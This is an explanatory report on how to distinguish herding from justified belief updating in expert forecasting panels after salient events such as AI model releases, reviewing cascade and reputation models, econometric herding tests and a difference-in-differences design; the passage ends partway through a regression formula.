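# Telling herding from belief updating in expert forecasts after salient events

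## Forecasts, updates and the reasons forecasters move together

A forecasting panel is a group of people, usually specialists or forecasters with a good record, who assign probabilities to future events and revise them as news arrives. Panels are most useful where there is no long statistical record to extrapolate from, as with forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). Panel members often revise in the same direction at the same time, especially after a salient event. A salient event is one that is widely noticed and that forecasters learn of at about the same time, such as the release of a new AI model.

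Suppose a panel's median probability that AI will reach some milestone by 2030 is 20%. A company then releases a model that does unexpectedly well on related tasks, the press covers it for a week, and at the next survey the median is 40%. The two medians alone don't show why the forecasts rose. Every member may have read the technical report and drawn the same conclusion. A few respected members may have moved first and the rest followed. Or the demonstration may have been so vivid that members independently overreacted to it.

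### Measuring an update

Bayes' rule gives the standard answer to how far a forecaster should move. It is simplest in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.25, and 40% means odds of 0.67. The rule is then a multiplication:

odds after the event = odds before the event × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the event if the milestone is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if the milestone is not coming. Going from 20% to 40% multiplies the odds by 2.67. A forecaster who makes that move because of the release implicitly claims that a release this good was 2.67 times as likely if AI will reach the milestone by 2030 as if it will not. Probabilities of 80% and 30% would give that ratio, and so would 8% and 3%. An event can therefore surprise everyone and still be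 weak evidence, if it was about equally unlikely in both cases.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1−p)), so 20% becomes −1.39 and 40% becomes −0.41, a move of 0.98. The same evidence adds 0.98 wherever a forecaster starts, but the change in percentage points varies. It moves a forecast from 5% to 12%, from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to 96%. Anyone comparing updates on questions with different starting points needs the log-odds scale.

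Pieces of evidence also add up in log-odds, provided they are independent given the true answer. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) gives a simple case in which all signals are equally reliable, so M good ones and N bad ones leave a person exactly where M−N good ones would have. A signal that is right 60% of the time is worth 0.405 in log-odds, so three good signals and one bad one come to 0.81. Most of the trouble with panels arises because their members' evidence is not independent. For example, two forecasters who read the same report have one piece of evidence about the milestone between them, not two.

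### Four causes of common movement

Suppose the release, properly weighed, justified a move from 20% to 30%, which is 0.54 in log-odds, but the panel moved by 0.98. In practice, the organisers don't know the size of the justified move, which is a large part of the difficulty. Shared evidence accounts for 0.54, because the members all saw the same release and it bore on the question. The remaining 0.44 has three possible explanations.

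Members may have learned from others, moving towards other people's forecasts by as much as the information in those forecasts warrants. If one member had tested the model for a month before its release, her jump to 50% is evidence, and colleagues can reasonably shift a little towards it. Members may instead have herded, giving other people's forecasts more weight than the information in them warrants. Or they may have overreacted to salience, moving too far because the event was vivid, without any influence from other forecasters.

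| Cause | Do other people's forecasts play a part? | Does the information justify the move? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | No | Yes |
| Learning from others | Yes | Yes |
| Herding | Yes | No |
| Overreaction to salience | No | No |

Forecasters can overreact to a salient event without influencing one another. Proof that a panel should have stopped at 30% is therefore not proof that its members herded, since forty people working independently could have made the same mistake. Herding can also make moves too small. Members who are reluctant to stray from a consensus of 20% may stop at 25% when the evidence called for 30%, and this is herding as much as following one another to 40% would be. The causes are not mutually exclusive, and a single forecaster may well be subject to all of them in the same week.

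### Spurious and intentional herding

Economists faced this problem earlier when studying financial markets. Bikhchandani and Sharma say an investor herds if she would have made an investment without knowing what others decided, but drops it on finding that they decided against it (or the reverse). They distinguish this "intentional herding" from "spurious herding", in which people with similar problems and similar information reach similar decisions. For example, many investors sell shares when interest rates rise suddenly, but each is responding to the interest rate rather than to the other investors. Devenow and Welch (1996), in *Rational herding in financial economics*, make the same point about investors who all buy "hot" stocks, who may just be acting independently on related information that reached them at the same time.

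These two terms do not correspond exactly to the four causes. Shared evidence is clearly a case of spurious herding. Intentional herding covers both learning from others and herding in the sense used here. A shared overreaction to a vivid event fits neither term well. It is not intentional herding because it involves no imitation, but Bikhchandani and Sharma describe spurious herding as an efficient outcome, and a shared mistake is not efficient.

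They also think it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to tell the two apart in market data, because so many things can affect an investment decision. They partly blame a lack of data on what market participants actually expect. A forecasting panel supplies that data, because its members write down their expectations as numbers, but it does not supply their reasons.

### Information cascades

One reason a sensible person might set aside what she knows and follow others is that they probably know something. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of two neighbouring restaurants. A hundred people know there is a 51% chance that restaurant A is better. Each also has a private tip, all equally reliable, and 99 of the tips favour B. The one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can infer that tip from the choice. It cancels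 her own tip, which favours B, so she relies on the 51% and also goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and reasons in the same way. All hundred eat at A, although their pooled tips make it practically certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, named the pattern. An information cascade occurs when it is best for a person, having seen what others did, to do the same without regard to her own information. Bikhchandani and Sharma walk through a version with investors who decide in turn on a project that is equally likely to be good or bad:

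1. Angela has only her private signal. It is good, and she invests.
2. Bob infers Angela's signal from her choice. If his own is good he invests. If it is bad, the two cancel and he tosses a coin. Say he invests.
3. Claire has a bad signal. It cancels Angela's good one, but Bob's choice remains, and he is more likely to have invested on a good signal than on a bad one. She invests. She would also have done so with a good signal.
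4. David sees three investments, but Claire's holds no information. He stands exactly where she stood, and invests too.

In this model, the chance that a cascade has begun after four people exceeds 93%, even when private signals are nearly worthless. When each signal is right 55% of the time, the eventual cascade goes the wrong way with probability 0.434, which is barely better than the 0.45 for a person deciding alone, however long the queue. Banerjee calls the loss to people further back a "herd externality". The second diner does the best she can for herself, and in doing so withholds her tip from everyone behind her. People who didn't yet know their places in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

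Economists call this rational herding, as the title of Devenow and Welch's survey does, but it is mostly not herding as this report uses the term. Claire is learning from others, because she gives Angela's and Bob's choices exactly the weight they deserve, even if the result is a disaster. David would be herding if he counted three investments as three good signals, because he would be treating Claire's uninformative choice as evidence. He would invest with or without this mistake, so an onlooker could not tell from his choice whether he was herding.

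Careful and careless imitators would respond differently to news. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that a public signal weaker than any one person's private signal can break a long cascade. The crowd's choices reflect the information of only a few early movers, and anyone who understands this will return to her own signal at the first contrary hint. A careless imitator who had watched a hundred people invest would not change course. In their numerical example, private signals are right 75% of the time, and with no public news the thousandth person finds a correct cascade under way with probability 0.81. An average of ten pieces of public news, scattered over the thousand decisions, raises that to 0.98. A salient event is public news of this kind, so a sudden joint move after a model release may mean that forecasters have stopped copying and are using their own information for the first time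 in months.

The model carries over only partly to forecasts, because a probability shows much more about how close a decision was than a diner's choice between two restaurants does. Suppose the restaurant tips are right 70% of the time and people announce a probability for A instead of walking in. After one tip for A, the second person would say 51% if her own tip favoured B and 85% if it favoured A. The third person can infer her tip from that number, and later tips soon outweigh the early one. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a general result by Lee that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, behaviour generically converges on the correct one. Full cascades are therefore less of a threat to a panel that states probabilities than to investors who act one after another.

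The protection depends on knowing who saw what. A panel member who finds ten forecasts at 40%, and does not know that nine of them follow the tenth, will count one person's evidence ten times. Giving forecasts as probabilities does not prevent this mistake, which is the same one the careless David makes.

### Reputation and reward

A forecaster may also follow others without caring what they know. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modelled managers who ignore substantive private information and mimic other managers' investments because they worry about how the labour market will rate them. Nobody in the model, including the managers themselves, knows which managers are able. Able managers see the same informative signal, while the rest see noise. A manager whose signal contradicts a colleague's choice copies him to protect her reputation. If she followed her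 signal and turned out wrong, she would look like someone who saw noise, but if she copies him and both turn out wrong, her employer can blame bad luck that struck two able people alike. Devenow and Welch trace the idea to Keynes, who thought that failing in a conventional way was better for a reputation than succeeding in an unconventional way.

Scharfstein and Stein believed that the argument works only if able managers tend to make the same errors. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this requirement came from a special assumption, that a manager's signal by itself tells her nothing about her own ability. With symmetric signals, this holds only if the two outcomes start out equally likely. For example, the good outcome might start at 60%, with signals at least that reliable. One manager invests on a good signal. The next gets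 a bad signal of the same quality, which cancels the first and puts her back at 60%. The good outcome is still more likely, so a manager who wants to look right backs it whatever her signal. Experts seldom start from exactly 50%, so reputational herding seems to be a fairly ordinary risk, at least on yes-or-no calls.

Devenow and Welch cite Rajan's evidence on New England banks, which closely resembles the panel's situation. The banks left their loan-loss reserves unchanged for many quarters while their losses mounted. Then one bank raised its reserves, and almost every other bank followed immediately. Rajan's explanation is that a weak bank can admit to bad loans without standing out once enough others are admitting to theirs. Some forecasters may likewise have believed 40% for a year but kept publishing 20% until a model release made the higher number respectable. Their published forecasts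 would then jump on the day of the release even though their beliefs hadn't changed.

Pay can have the same effect as reputation. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe fund managers whose pay rises with their own results and falls as a benchmark's results rise. A cautious manager on such a contract shifts her portfolio towards the benchmark by more than the benchmark's information alone would justify. A panel that pays its members for their score relative to the group average gives cautious members a similar reason to stay close to it. A single prize for the best forecaster has the opposite effect, since nobody can win it by copying. Some people also imitate because they dislike standing apart, and Bikhchandani and Sharma list this intrinsic preference for conformity alongside information and pay.

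### What copied forecasts are worth

Ten forecasts copied from one another provide less evidence than ten independent ones, sometimes far less. Suppose ten people, each of whom is right 60% of the time, all answer yes to a yes-or-no question. If they judged independently, each answer adds 0.405 to the log-odds of yes, and someone who began at 50% should move to 98%. If nine of them copied the tenth, the ten answers together add only 0.405, and that person should move to 60%.

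A little copying does no harm and can help. *Phase coexistence in a forecasting game*, by Curty and Marsili, models forecasters who either look for information, and are then right with probability p, or adopt the majority view among a few others picked at random. When copiers are scarce, they are right more often than the information seekers because they pool what several people found. Their success leads more forecasters to copy until neither strategy has an edge. At that point nearly everyone copies, and the whole group is wrong with probability 1−p, as often as one forecaster working alone. If p is 0.55, the group is wrong 45% of the time, while the majority among a thousand independent forecasters of the same quality would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

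The right correction to the panel's 40% depends on why its members moved there. If they herded, the median reflects fewer independent judgements than the size of the panel suggests, and forecasts that members made before seeing anyone else's deserve extra weight. If they overreacted to a vivid event, those early forecasts contain the same error as the later ones, and recruiting more members would not help. The sensible correction is then to move the median part of the way back towards 20%. If they all weighed the release correctly, 40% can stand, but their agreement is no reason to go higher, because all forty people were responding to the same evidence.

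## What forecasts alone reveal about herding

A panel's records usually show who gave which forecast and when, and later how each question turned out. They seldom show what a member had read or whose forecasts she had seen. Economists have looked for herding in such records for more than thirty years, mostly in forecasts of company profits, inflation, growth and exchange rates. These subjects suit statistical tests far better than AI milestones do, because the same people forecast the same quantity dozens of times and soon learn the outcome. Even so, it is hard to tell a person who follows her group from one who merely resembles it, because both produce much the same forecasts, which economists call the reflection problem.

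### Small disagreements and large errors

The simplest test compares how far forecasters are from the truth with how far they are from one another. Guedj and Bouchaud (2004), in *Experts' earning forecasts*, applied it to stock analysts' forecasts of annual earnings per share between 1987 and 2004. Their sample covered 1,663 companies in the US, 445 in the EU, 402 in Japan and 302 in Britain, with about 11 analysts to each US company. They calculated

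herding ratio = typical error of the average forecast ÷ typical disagreement among analysts

The ratio was about 7 for EU companies, 10 for US companies in the S&P index, 20 for Japanese and British companies, and 40 for all US companies together. Guedj and Bouchaud thought that rational analysts would have a ratio near 1, because they would agree and be right when their information was good and disagree when it was ambiguous. On this argument, analysts who agreed and were badly wrong must have copied one another.

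The argument leaves out surprises that nobody could have foreseen. Suppose eleven analysts work in separate rooms and their forecasts of a company's profit differ by about £1 million. A fire then cuts the profit by £10 million. The average forecast is wrong by about £10 million, so the ratio of error to disagreement is about 10, even though no analyst copied another. In general, if the shared surprise has typical size U, disagreement has typical size D and there are n independent forecasters, the typical error of their average is √(U² + D²/n). When U is much larger than D, the ratio is close to U/D. With no shared surprise, the eleven analysts' private errors would mostly cancel and the ratio would be about 0.3, so even a ratio of 1 requires some common error.

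Copying can cause shared errors, but so can fires, recessions and misleading company statements. The gap between 10 for the S&P companies and 40 for all US companies could mean that analysts copy more when they cover small firms, or equally that small firms' profits are harder to predict, and Guedj and Bouchaud did find larger errors for them.

On yes-or-no questions, the ratio of typical error to disagreement among forecasters is large almost by construction. Suppose a panel's members give each of many events about a 20% chance, and 20% of the events happen. Outcomes count as 0 or 1, so the typical error is √(0.2 × 0.8), or 40 percentage points. If the members differ from one another by 4 points, the ratio is 10, even though their forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

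The ratio is still a useful warning against treating agreement as precision. Guedj and Bouchaud found a correlation of 0.46 between the analysts' disagreement about a company and the size of their error, so investors could learn something about the likely error from the disagreement. But the analysts were typically wrong even when they agreed completely. If a panel's forecasts bunch tightly around 40% after a model release, that doesn't show that 40% is accurate to within a few points.

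### Regressions on the earlier consensus

Other tests look for the consensus's influence on each forecaster. They use regression, which estimates how much one quantity changes, on average, when another changes by one unit. Clements (2018), in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, examined three of them:

1. The forecast test explains a person's new forecast by her own earlier forecast and the earlier consensus. If the consensus has any weight, she appears to be imitating.
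2. The revision test relates her revision to the earlier gap between her forecast and the consensus. If she comes down after standing above the consensus and goes up after standing below it, she appears to be herding.
3. The error test relates her error (the outcome minus her forecast) to the gap between her forecast and the earlier consensus. A forecaster who privately expects growth of 4%, sees a consensus of 2% and publishes 3% will tend to find that growth beats her forecast. A positive slope therefore suggests herding. A negative slope suggests anti-herding, in which forecasters exaggerate their differences from the consensus.

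In his revision test, Clements takes the consensus from a survey before the earlier of the two forecasts, so the forecaster could already have considered it. If she uses information efficiently, that old consensus should not help predict how she revises her forecast.

He then worked out what the tests would show if forecasters never looked at one another. In his model, a quantity such as inflation depends on its own last value plus a new shock. Every forecaster knows the last value and has a private signal about the next one. Her best forecast is

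(1 − w) × projection from the last value + w × private signal

where w is the variance of the shock divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the signal's error. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) Forecasters in this model disagree because their signals differ, but they weight the signals correctly and all the tests correctly find no herding. Private information alone does no damage.

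The trouble starts with noise, by which Clements means any part of a forecast that does not make it more accurate. A typing error is noise, but so are a faulty model, a fixed belief about long-run inflation, and too much or too little weight on a good signal. A forecaster who minds overestimates more than underestimates also adds noise in this sense, even though she may be acting sensibly. With noise in the model, the slope in both the revision test and the error test becomes

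slope = −V / (V + G)

where V is the variance of the noise and G is the variance of the informative part of the gap between the forecast and the earlier consensus. If half the variation in the gap is noise, both slopes are −0.5. The revision test counts that as herding and the error test counts it as anti-herding, though the forecasters have done neither.

For example, a panel member might, on reflection, put 20% on a milestone, the same as everyone else, but write 30% in May because she is in an optimistic mood. By June the mood has passed and she writes 20%, which looks like a retreat to the consensus. Forecasts like her May one are also too high on average, so anyone who compares them with outcomes will think she exaggerated her disagreement.

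A mistake about timing can be worse than noise. If a researcher wrongly assumes that forecasters already knew the consensus of the survey they were answering, the slope of the revision test in Clements's model is −1, with or without noise, which would indicate complete herding. The slope is −1 because each forecaster's private signal contains an error that sets her apart from the average. When the official figure comes out, that error becomes irrelevant, and her next forecast drops it entirely.

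### Sticky and noisy information

Clements also considers two theories in which forecasters lack information that the consensus contains. Under sticky information, only some forecasters update in any period, but those who update learn all the available information. Someone who updates in spring and not again until autumn will then make the revision that the consensus made in summer. She will seem to be following the others, although she has only read the same news later. A panel member who reads a technical report three weeks after a model's release would produce the same pattern.

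Under noisy information, everyone updates all the time but sees only imperfect signals of the true value, never the value itself. Private errors cancel in the average, so the consensus reflects more information than most individual forecasts. The consensus therefore predicts a forecaster's next revision even if she never looks at it, because her later signals tend to move her forecast towards the truth. The revision test again suggests herding, while the error test again suggests anti-herding.

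Clements acknowledges that it is odd for this second theory to assume that forecasters ignore a consensus that would improve their forecasts. He does not claim that his tests can distinguish such forecasters from herders, and he leaves that problem to future research.

Long-range questions resemble the noisy case more than the model in which everyone knows the last value. Statisticians publish an inflation figure every quarter, and it settles most of the previous quarter's disagreements. If the question is whether AI will reach a milestone by 2030, panel members may hold different evidence for years, with no official figure to settle their disagreements. The regressions would then tend to show a pull towards the consensus even if the members had never met.

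### What the tests found among US forecasters

Clements ran the tests on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects quarterly forecasts of inflation, growth and other economic quantities. He gives the dates of the data as 1981–2013 in the abstract, but in the paper he describes 181 surveys beginning in 1968. He ran every regression separately for each of the roughly 150 people who had given at least ten usable forecasts at each horizon.

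One part of the forecast test still works when forecasts are noisy. The new forecast can be written as b times the person's own earlier forecast plus c times the earlier consensus. Noise makes c positive, because the consensus helps correct the noise in the person's earlier forecast, but b and c still sum to one. Clements therefore also checked whether the sum differed from one. The ranges below cover the different forecast horizons, and each result had to be significant at the 5% level.

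| Result for an individual forecaster | Inflation | Output growth |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier consensus has some weight (apparent imitation) | 24–31% | 20–29% |
| Revisions go towards the earlier consensus (apparent herding) | 57–67% | 34–59% |
| Errors suggest exaggerated differences (apparent anti-herding) | 58–66% | 30–58% |
| Weights b and c do not sum to one | 17–18% | 13–20% |

Taken literally, the results mean that about half of these economists drift towards their colleagues and about half deliberately keep away from them. Noise would produce this contradiction, and it would also make the numbers in the last row the smallest, as they are. Clements concludes that the pattern suggests no herding, and that disagreement among the forecasters mostly reflects noise or noisy information. Raising the minimum number of forecasts per person from ten to thirty did not change the pattern.

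His case against the usual tests is stronger than his case that nobody herded. A test at the 5% level flags about one forecaster in twenty by chance, so 13–20% is more than chance would produce, although noisy information could account for the excess. Checking the sum of the weights withstands noise, but it can also miss real herding. A forecaster who combines 70% of her earlier forecast with 30% of the earlier consensus, then adds the latest news, is herding, but her weights still sum to one.

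The result casts doubt on much earlier work. Clements lists twenty studies of herding among economic and business forecasters, and all but one found herding or anti-herding. His companion paper, *Assessing Macro-Forecaster Herding* (2018), combines forecasts of a fixed event with forecasts at a fixed distance ahead to determine when a forecaster uses the consensus in a way consistent with improving her accuracy and when she uses it for other motives. This is close to the distinction between learning from others and herding, but the method requires many forecasts of both kinds from the same person.

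### Overshooting the consensus

The error test resembles an older one that uses only the direction of each error. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati designed the older test for stock analysts' earnings forecasts in *Who herds?* (2006). Among forecasts above the earlier consensus, it measures the share that were also above the actual result. Among forecasts below the consensus, it measures the share that were also below the result. The statistic S is the average of the two shares.

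An analyst who publishes the median of her beliefs thinks the result is equally likely to fall above or below her forecast, so S should be 0.5. If she herds, she shades her forecast towards the consensus. Her forecasts above the consensus are then too low and those below it too high, so they overshoot less than half the time and S falls below 0.5. If she exaggerates her differences from the consensus, S rises above 0.5.

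Averaging the two shares keeps a shock like the fire in the earlier example from biasing the test. If an industry does unexpectedly badly, the share of high forecasts that overshoot might rise to 70% while the share of low forecasts that undershoot falls to 30%, which leaves the average at 0.5. Shared optimism cancels out in the same way. Bernhardt and colleagues say that the test is also robust to correlated information among analysts, news that arrives during the forecasting period, and differences between the earnings that analysts forecast and those that researchers record.

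They found that analysts anti-herd, systematically overshooting the consensus in the direction of their private information. Guedj and Bouchaud concluded the opposite about the same profession, using a ratio that fails in the situation where the S statistic remains reliable.

This protection also keeps S from detecting an overreaction to a salient event that the whole panel shares. If a vivid demonstration pushes every member's forecast too high, the shared errors cancel out of S, just as the fire does, and S can be exactly 0.5 even though the panel has badly overreacted.

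Noise can also look like anti-herding, because a forecast that is above the consensus due to a passing mood is likely to be too high, which raises S. Overconfidence is another possible explanation. Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found that analysts on average give their private information more weight than is efficient, which an overconfident analyst could do without thinking about her colleagues. They also found more overweighting when the forecast was more favourable than the consensus. Overconfidence alone doesn't obviously explain that difference, so incentives may also be involved.

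Stubbornness could have a similar effect. Beshears and Milkman (2011), in *Do Sell-Side Stock Analysts Exhibit Escalation of Commitment?*, found that analysts whose forecasts departed from the consensus and proved wrong became more committed to an unusual view of the company. Someone who clings to a mistaken opinion will overshoot the consensus repeatedly without trying to be different.

The S statistic also fails when applied directly to probabilities of yes-or-no events. Suppose the forecasts above a panel's consensus average 40%, those below it average 20%, and both groups are well calibrated. A probability exceeds the outcome whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 60% of the time for the high group. It falls short whenever the event does happen, which is 20% of the time for the low group. S is 0.40, so the test would indicate herding even though both groups are well calibrated. The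 error test avoids this fault because each group's errors average zero.

*Who herds?* has not settled the matter for analysts either. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* uses a result from game theory. When there are fewer forecasters, their forecasts should spread out if they want to be close to one another and draw together if they want to stand apart. Mergers of brokerage houses provide a natural experiment because they change the number of forecasters, and the change does not begin with news about the company. The record of forecasts alone lacks such a change. The study found strong evidence of an incentive to herd, but this does not establish that analysts do herd, since they might want to stay close to their colleagues and still overrate their own information.

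### Thirty years of exchange-rate forecasts

*Herding in the foreign exchange market*, a recent European Central Bank working paper by Allayioti and Garratt, compares several of these tests. It uses monthly forecasts of nine currencies against the US dollar from 1995 to 2024. Most of the forecasters worked at investment banks, and each currency typically had 40 to 50 forecasters.

When Allayioti and Garratt assumed that forecasters knew the consensus at the time of their earlier forecast, the revision test indicated herding in nearly nine out of ten regressions. When they used an older consensus, the share fell to a little under half. They take this as a sign that much of the apparent herding was a statistical artefact, and Clements's slope of −1 supports this interpretation. But an older consensus would also hide real herding. For the one-month forecasts, the consensus was three months older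 than the forecast they compared it with, and currency strategists who copy one another are unlikely to copy views that old.

The error test instead found anti-herding more often than herding. They write that 31% of results showed anti-herding and 18% showed herding, but the shares they tabulate average about 50% and 2%. The S statistic was above 0.5 for about 77% of forecasters.

They also pooled the forecasters for each currency. With the older consensus, the slopes of the revision test ran from −0.83 to −0.91, which would mean strong herding. The slopes of the error test ran from −0.14 to −0.32, which would mean anti-herding. The American survey produced the same contradiction, and noise could again explain it. Noise is especially plausible for exchange rates because the forecasts were so poor. At one month, the typical error of the average forecast was 30–53% larger than the error from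 assuming the rate would not change.

Allayioti and Garratt tested for overreaction by relating each forecast error to the forecaster's own latest revision. If forecasts tend to be too high after forecasters raise them, the forecasters have overreacted. The pooled results were significant for one of nine currencies at one month, five at three months and all nine at six months, and most of the slopes indicated overreaction. Adding the forecaster's distance from the consensus made very little difference.

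They read this as support for anti-herding, but a forecaster who overreacts to her own news could produce the same pattern without wanting to stand out. Noise also complicates this reading, because a passing mood affects both the revision and the error. Their broader conclusion, which is more cautious and better supported, is that differences among the forecasters mainly reflect varied beliefs and noise, with no robust evidence of herding. They do suggest that currency strategists gain more from a bold forecast that proves correct than from staying close to the consensus. Members of a panel on AI may have quite different incentives, so the finding may not apply to them even if it is right about banks.

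### Whether people follow a consensus that is right

If forecasters move with the consensus because they have the same good information, they should do so more strongly when the consensus is right. *Herding among security analysts* (Welch, 2000) tested this on recommendations to buy or sell shares. An analyst's recommendation influenced those of the next two analysts, and Welch traced this influence to short-lived information in the latest revisions. The prevailing consensus also influenced analysts, but no more strongly when it correctly predicted later share prices. Welch concluded that analysts follow the consensus based on little information. They also followed it more in favourable market conditions, which he thought might make rising markets more fragile.

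This design is better than the ratio of error to disagreement at separating shared evidence from influence, because analysts who independently held sound information would agree more with a correct consensus than with a mistaken one. It is less good at separating learning from herding. An analyst who knows that the consensus is right 60% of the time, but not which times, should give it the same weight every time. Her forecasts would then show the pattern of influence Welch found, even if that weight was exactly right. To find out whether it was too large, a researcher needs some control over what the analyst sees, as in experiments that show the consensus to some forecasters and hide it from others.

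Analysts who make buy or sell recommendations also choose from only a few options, like the diners choosing between two restaurants in Banerjee's example, so cascades are more likely in recommendations than in numerical forecasts. Welch's result and the anti-herding that Bernhardt and colleagues found in earnings forecasts could therefore both be correct.

*Analysts might herd but don't trample investors* (Emory Business, 2011) describes Jegadeesh and Kim's study of recommendations for 5,714 companies between 1993 and 2005. Share prices responded more when an analyst moved away from the consensus than when one moved towards it. Jegadeesh thinks this is because investors know analysts herd and discount their recommendations accordingly. But moves towards the consensus would be less surprising even if every analyst were honest and independent, because investors already know the consensus and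 noise alone would make analysts tend to return to it. The price responses show how much news investors found in each kind of move, but are only indirect evidence of why analysts made it.

The order in which analysts publish helps somewhat with Welch's question, because an earlier recommendation can influence a later one but not the reverse. The order does not show whether the influence was informational, reputational or naive, the three kinds of herding that *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* lists.

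### Trading accuracy against closeness to others

The tests so far look for a pattern and then ask what could have caused it. A structural model starts from the other end, with an assumption about what forecasters want, and estimates how strongly they want it. Satopää, Jia and Keppo, in *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts*, build on a model that Morris and Shin published in 2002. In that model every expert sees the same public signal and also has a private one. All the experts forecast at the same moment, and each chooses the number that minimises

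(1 − r) × expected squared error + r × average squared distance from the other experts' forecasts

The number r measures herding. At r = 0 an expert cares only about accuracy, and at r = 1 only about being close to the others. She can't see the other forecasts, but she knows that everyone has the public signal, so leaning on it is the best way to stay near them. Precision is one divided by the variance of a signal's error. If the private signal has precision A and the public one has precision B, she gives her private signal a weight of

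(1 − r)A / ((1 − r)A + B)

An accurate forecaster would give her private evidence a weight of A/(A + B). Suppose an expert's private evidence suggests that a technology will arrive in 2040, the public evidence suggests 2030, and the two are equally reliable. Without herding, she forecasts 2035. At r = 0.5, the weight on her private evidence falls from a half to a third, and she forecasts 2033.

Morris and Shin showed that public information can make such experts less accurate. Suppose the private signal has an average squared error of 1, r is 0.75, and a public signal is a tenth as precise. A forecaster who cared only about accuracy would give the public signal little weight and cut her average squared error to 0.91. In equilibrium, the herding experts give it so much weight that their error rises to 1.33. A much-discussed but uninformative event could make a panel of conformists less accurate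 in the same way.

Point forecasts alone are not enough to determine r. Forecasts may cluster near the public signal because experts want to agree, or because they have little private information and rightly rely on what everyone knows. Infinitely many combinations of r and the two precisions fit the same set of point forecasts, however many experts take part.

Satopää and colleagues therefore use forecasts that give a whole range of possibilities, each summarised by a mean and a variance. They replace squared error with the logarithmic score, which penalises an expert according to how improbable her forecast made the actual outcome. They replace the distance between two forecasts with the amount by which her expected score would suffer if the other expert's distribution were the correct one. The means come out as in Morris and Shin's model, but the variances contain new information:

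reported variance = d + a × (private signal − public signal)²

Without herding, a is zero and everyone reports the same variance. When r is between 0 and 1, a is positive, so experts whose private evidence lies far from the public signal report wider ranges. A wider range protects them by giving some probability to the values the other experts will probably forecast. In the technology example, suppose each source of evidence has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 5 years. The correct standard deviation for the combined forecast is then 3.5 years. At r = 0.5, the expert who forecasts 2033 reports 4.6 years, and an expert whose two sources agreed would report 4.2 years.

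With enough experts, a single question now narrows the possible values of r and the signal precisions to two sets. In one simulation the true values were r = 0.1 and a precision of 1 for both signals, but r = 0.31 with precisions of about 2.20 and 0.64 fitted equally well. Asking several questions with the same r but different amounts of information is enough to choose between the two. Wider ranges also remove the harm from public information that Morris and Shin described, at least when herding is strong or the public signal is very poor. Numerical results suggest that better information always helps experts who report distributions.

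The researchers applied the model to European Central Bank surveys of inflation, growth and unemployment from 1999 to 2019, with about 40 forecasts for each outcome, and to survey data from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. According to the abstract of the published *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts*, experts put an average of about 19% of their effort into similarity, which corresponds to an r of about 0.19. This is mild herding, and in the example above it would move the forecast about half a year from 2035. The estimate rose from 1999 to 2007, dropped sharply during the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and rose again until 2019. Because the crisis was a salient event, the drop is some evidence against the idea that forecasters always herd when something dramatic happens.

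The reliability of the 19% figure depends on how well the model describes real forecasters. Satopää and colleagues compared it with a version that had no herding. On forecasts held back from the fitting, the herding model did better in only 45% of the 471 European cases, although the likelihood ratio across them was 1.66 in its favour. It did better in 56.5% of the 232 American cases. It did better in 82% of the 56 European cases where the estimated r was above 0.4, but those are the cases in which the data already looked most like the model.

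The model also assumes that all experts have equally good information, and the researchers leave differences between experts to future work. A well-informed expert should make a forecast further from the public signal and report a narrower range, which would hide herding. A careless expert may make a forecast far from the signal and report a wide range because she is unsure, which would look like herding. Nobody can say in advance which effect is larger.

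Despite these faults, the model suggests a way to tell herding from overreaction to salience. Both pull forecasts towards a public signal such as a model release. An expert who overrates the release thinks she has learned more than she has, so she should report too narrow a range, while one who leans on it to stay near her colleagues should report too wide a range. A single probability on a yes-or-no question doesn't give a range, so to use this difference a panel would have to ask about dates or quantities and collect full distributions before and after the event.

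## Comparing changes on affected and unaffected questions

Forecasts on unaffected questions can show how far a panel would have moved on an affected question if the event had given no evidence about it. Forecasts on the affected question alone can't show this. Suppose a panel raises its forecast of an AI milestone after a company releases a new model. If the same people also raise their forecasts that battery prices will fall, something other than the evidence in the release has probably influenced them.

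### The design step by step

The researcher needs two sets of questions, which she should select before the event if she can. The event is evidence on the answers to the affected questions. The unaffected questions are similar, but the event is no evidence on their answers, or almost none. She then proceeds as follows:

1. Before the event, every panel member gives a probability for every question in both sets.
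2. After the event, the same members answer the same questions again.
3. The researcher converts each probability to log-odds and subtracts the earlier value from the later one.
4. She averages these changes separately for the affected and the unaffected questions.
5. She subtracts the average change on unaffected questions from the average change on affected questions.

The difference-in-differences is the change on the affected questions minus the change on the unaffected questions. For example, if forecasts rise from 20% to about 40% on the affected questions (+1.0 in log-odds) and from 30% to about 34% on the unaffected questions (+0.2), the difference-in-differences is 0.8.

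The comparison requires the same forecasters in both surveys. If three sceptics skip the second survey, the panel's average rises even if nobody changes their mind. The researcher also needs individual forecasts rather than medians. If three members move from 10%, 20% and 30% to 20%, 20% and 60%, respectively, the median stays at 20% but their log-odds rise by an average of 0.69.

Economists mostly use difference-in-differences to compare groups of people, such as workers in states that raised the minimum wage and workers in states that didn't. Here the same people answer all the questions, and the comparison is between questions. Evaluation researchers call the unaffected outcomes "nonequivalent dependent variables" (Coryn and Hobson, 2011, *Using nonequivalent dependent variables to reduce internal validity threats in quasi‐experiments*). Epidemiologists call them negative controls. *Negative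 controls* (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023) defines one as a variable that the exposure under study does not affect, so any association between the two must be spurious. If people who take a heart drug also break fewer legs, for instance, they were probably more careful or healthier to begin with.

A regression gives the same answer as the subtraction and can accommodate more surveys:

log-odds = a + b + D × affected × after + error

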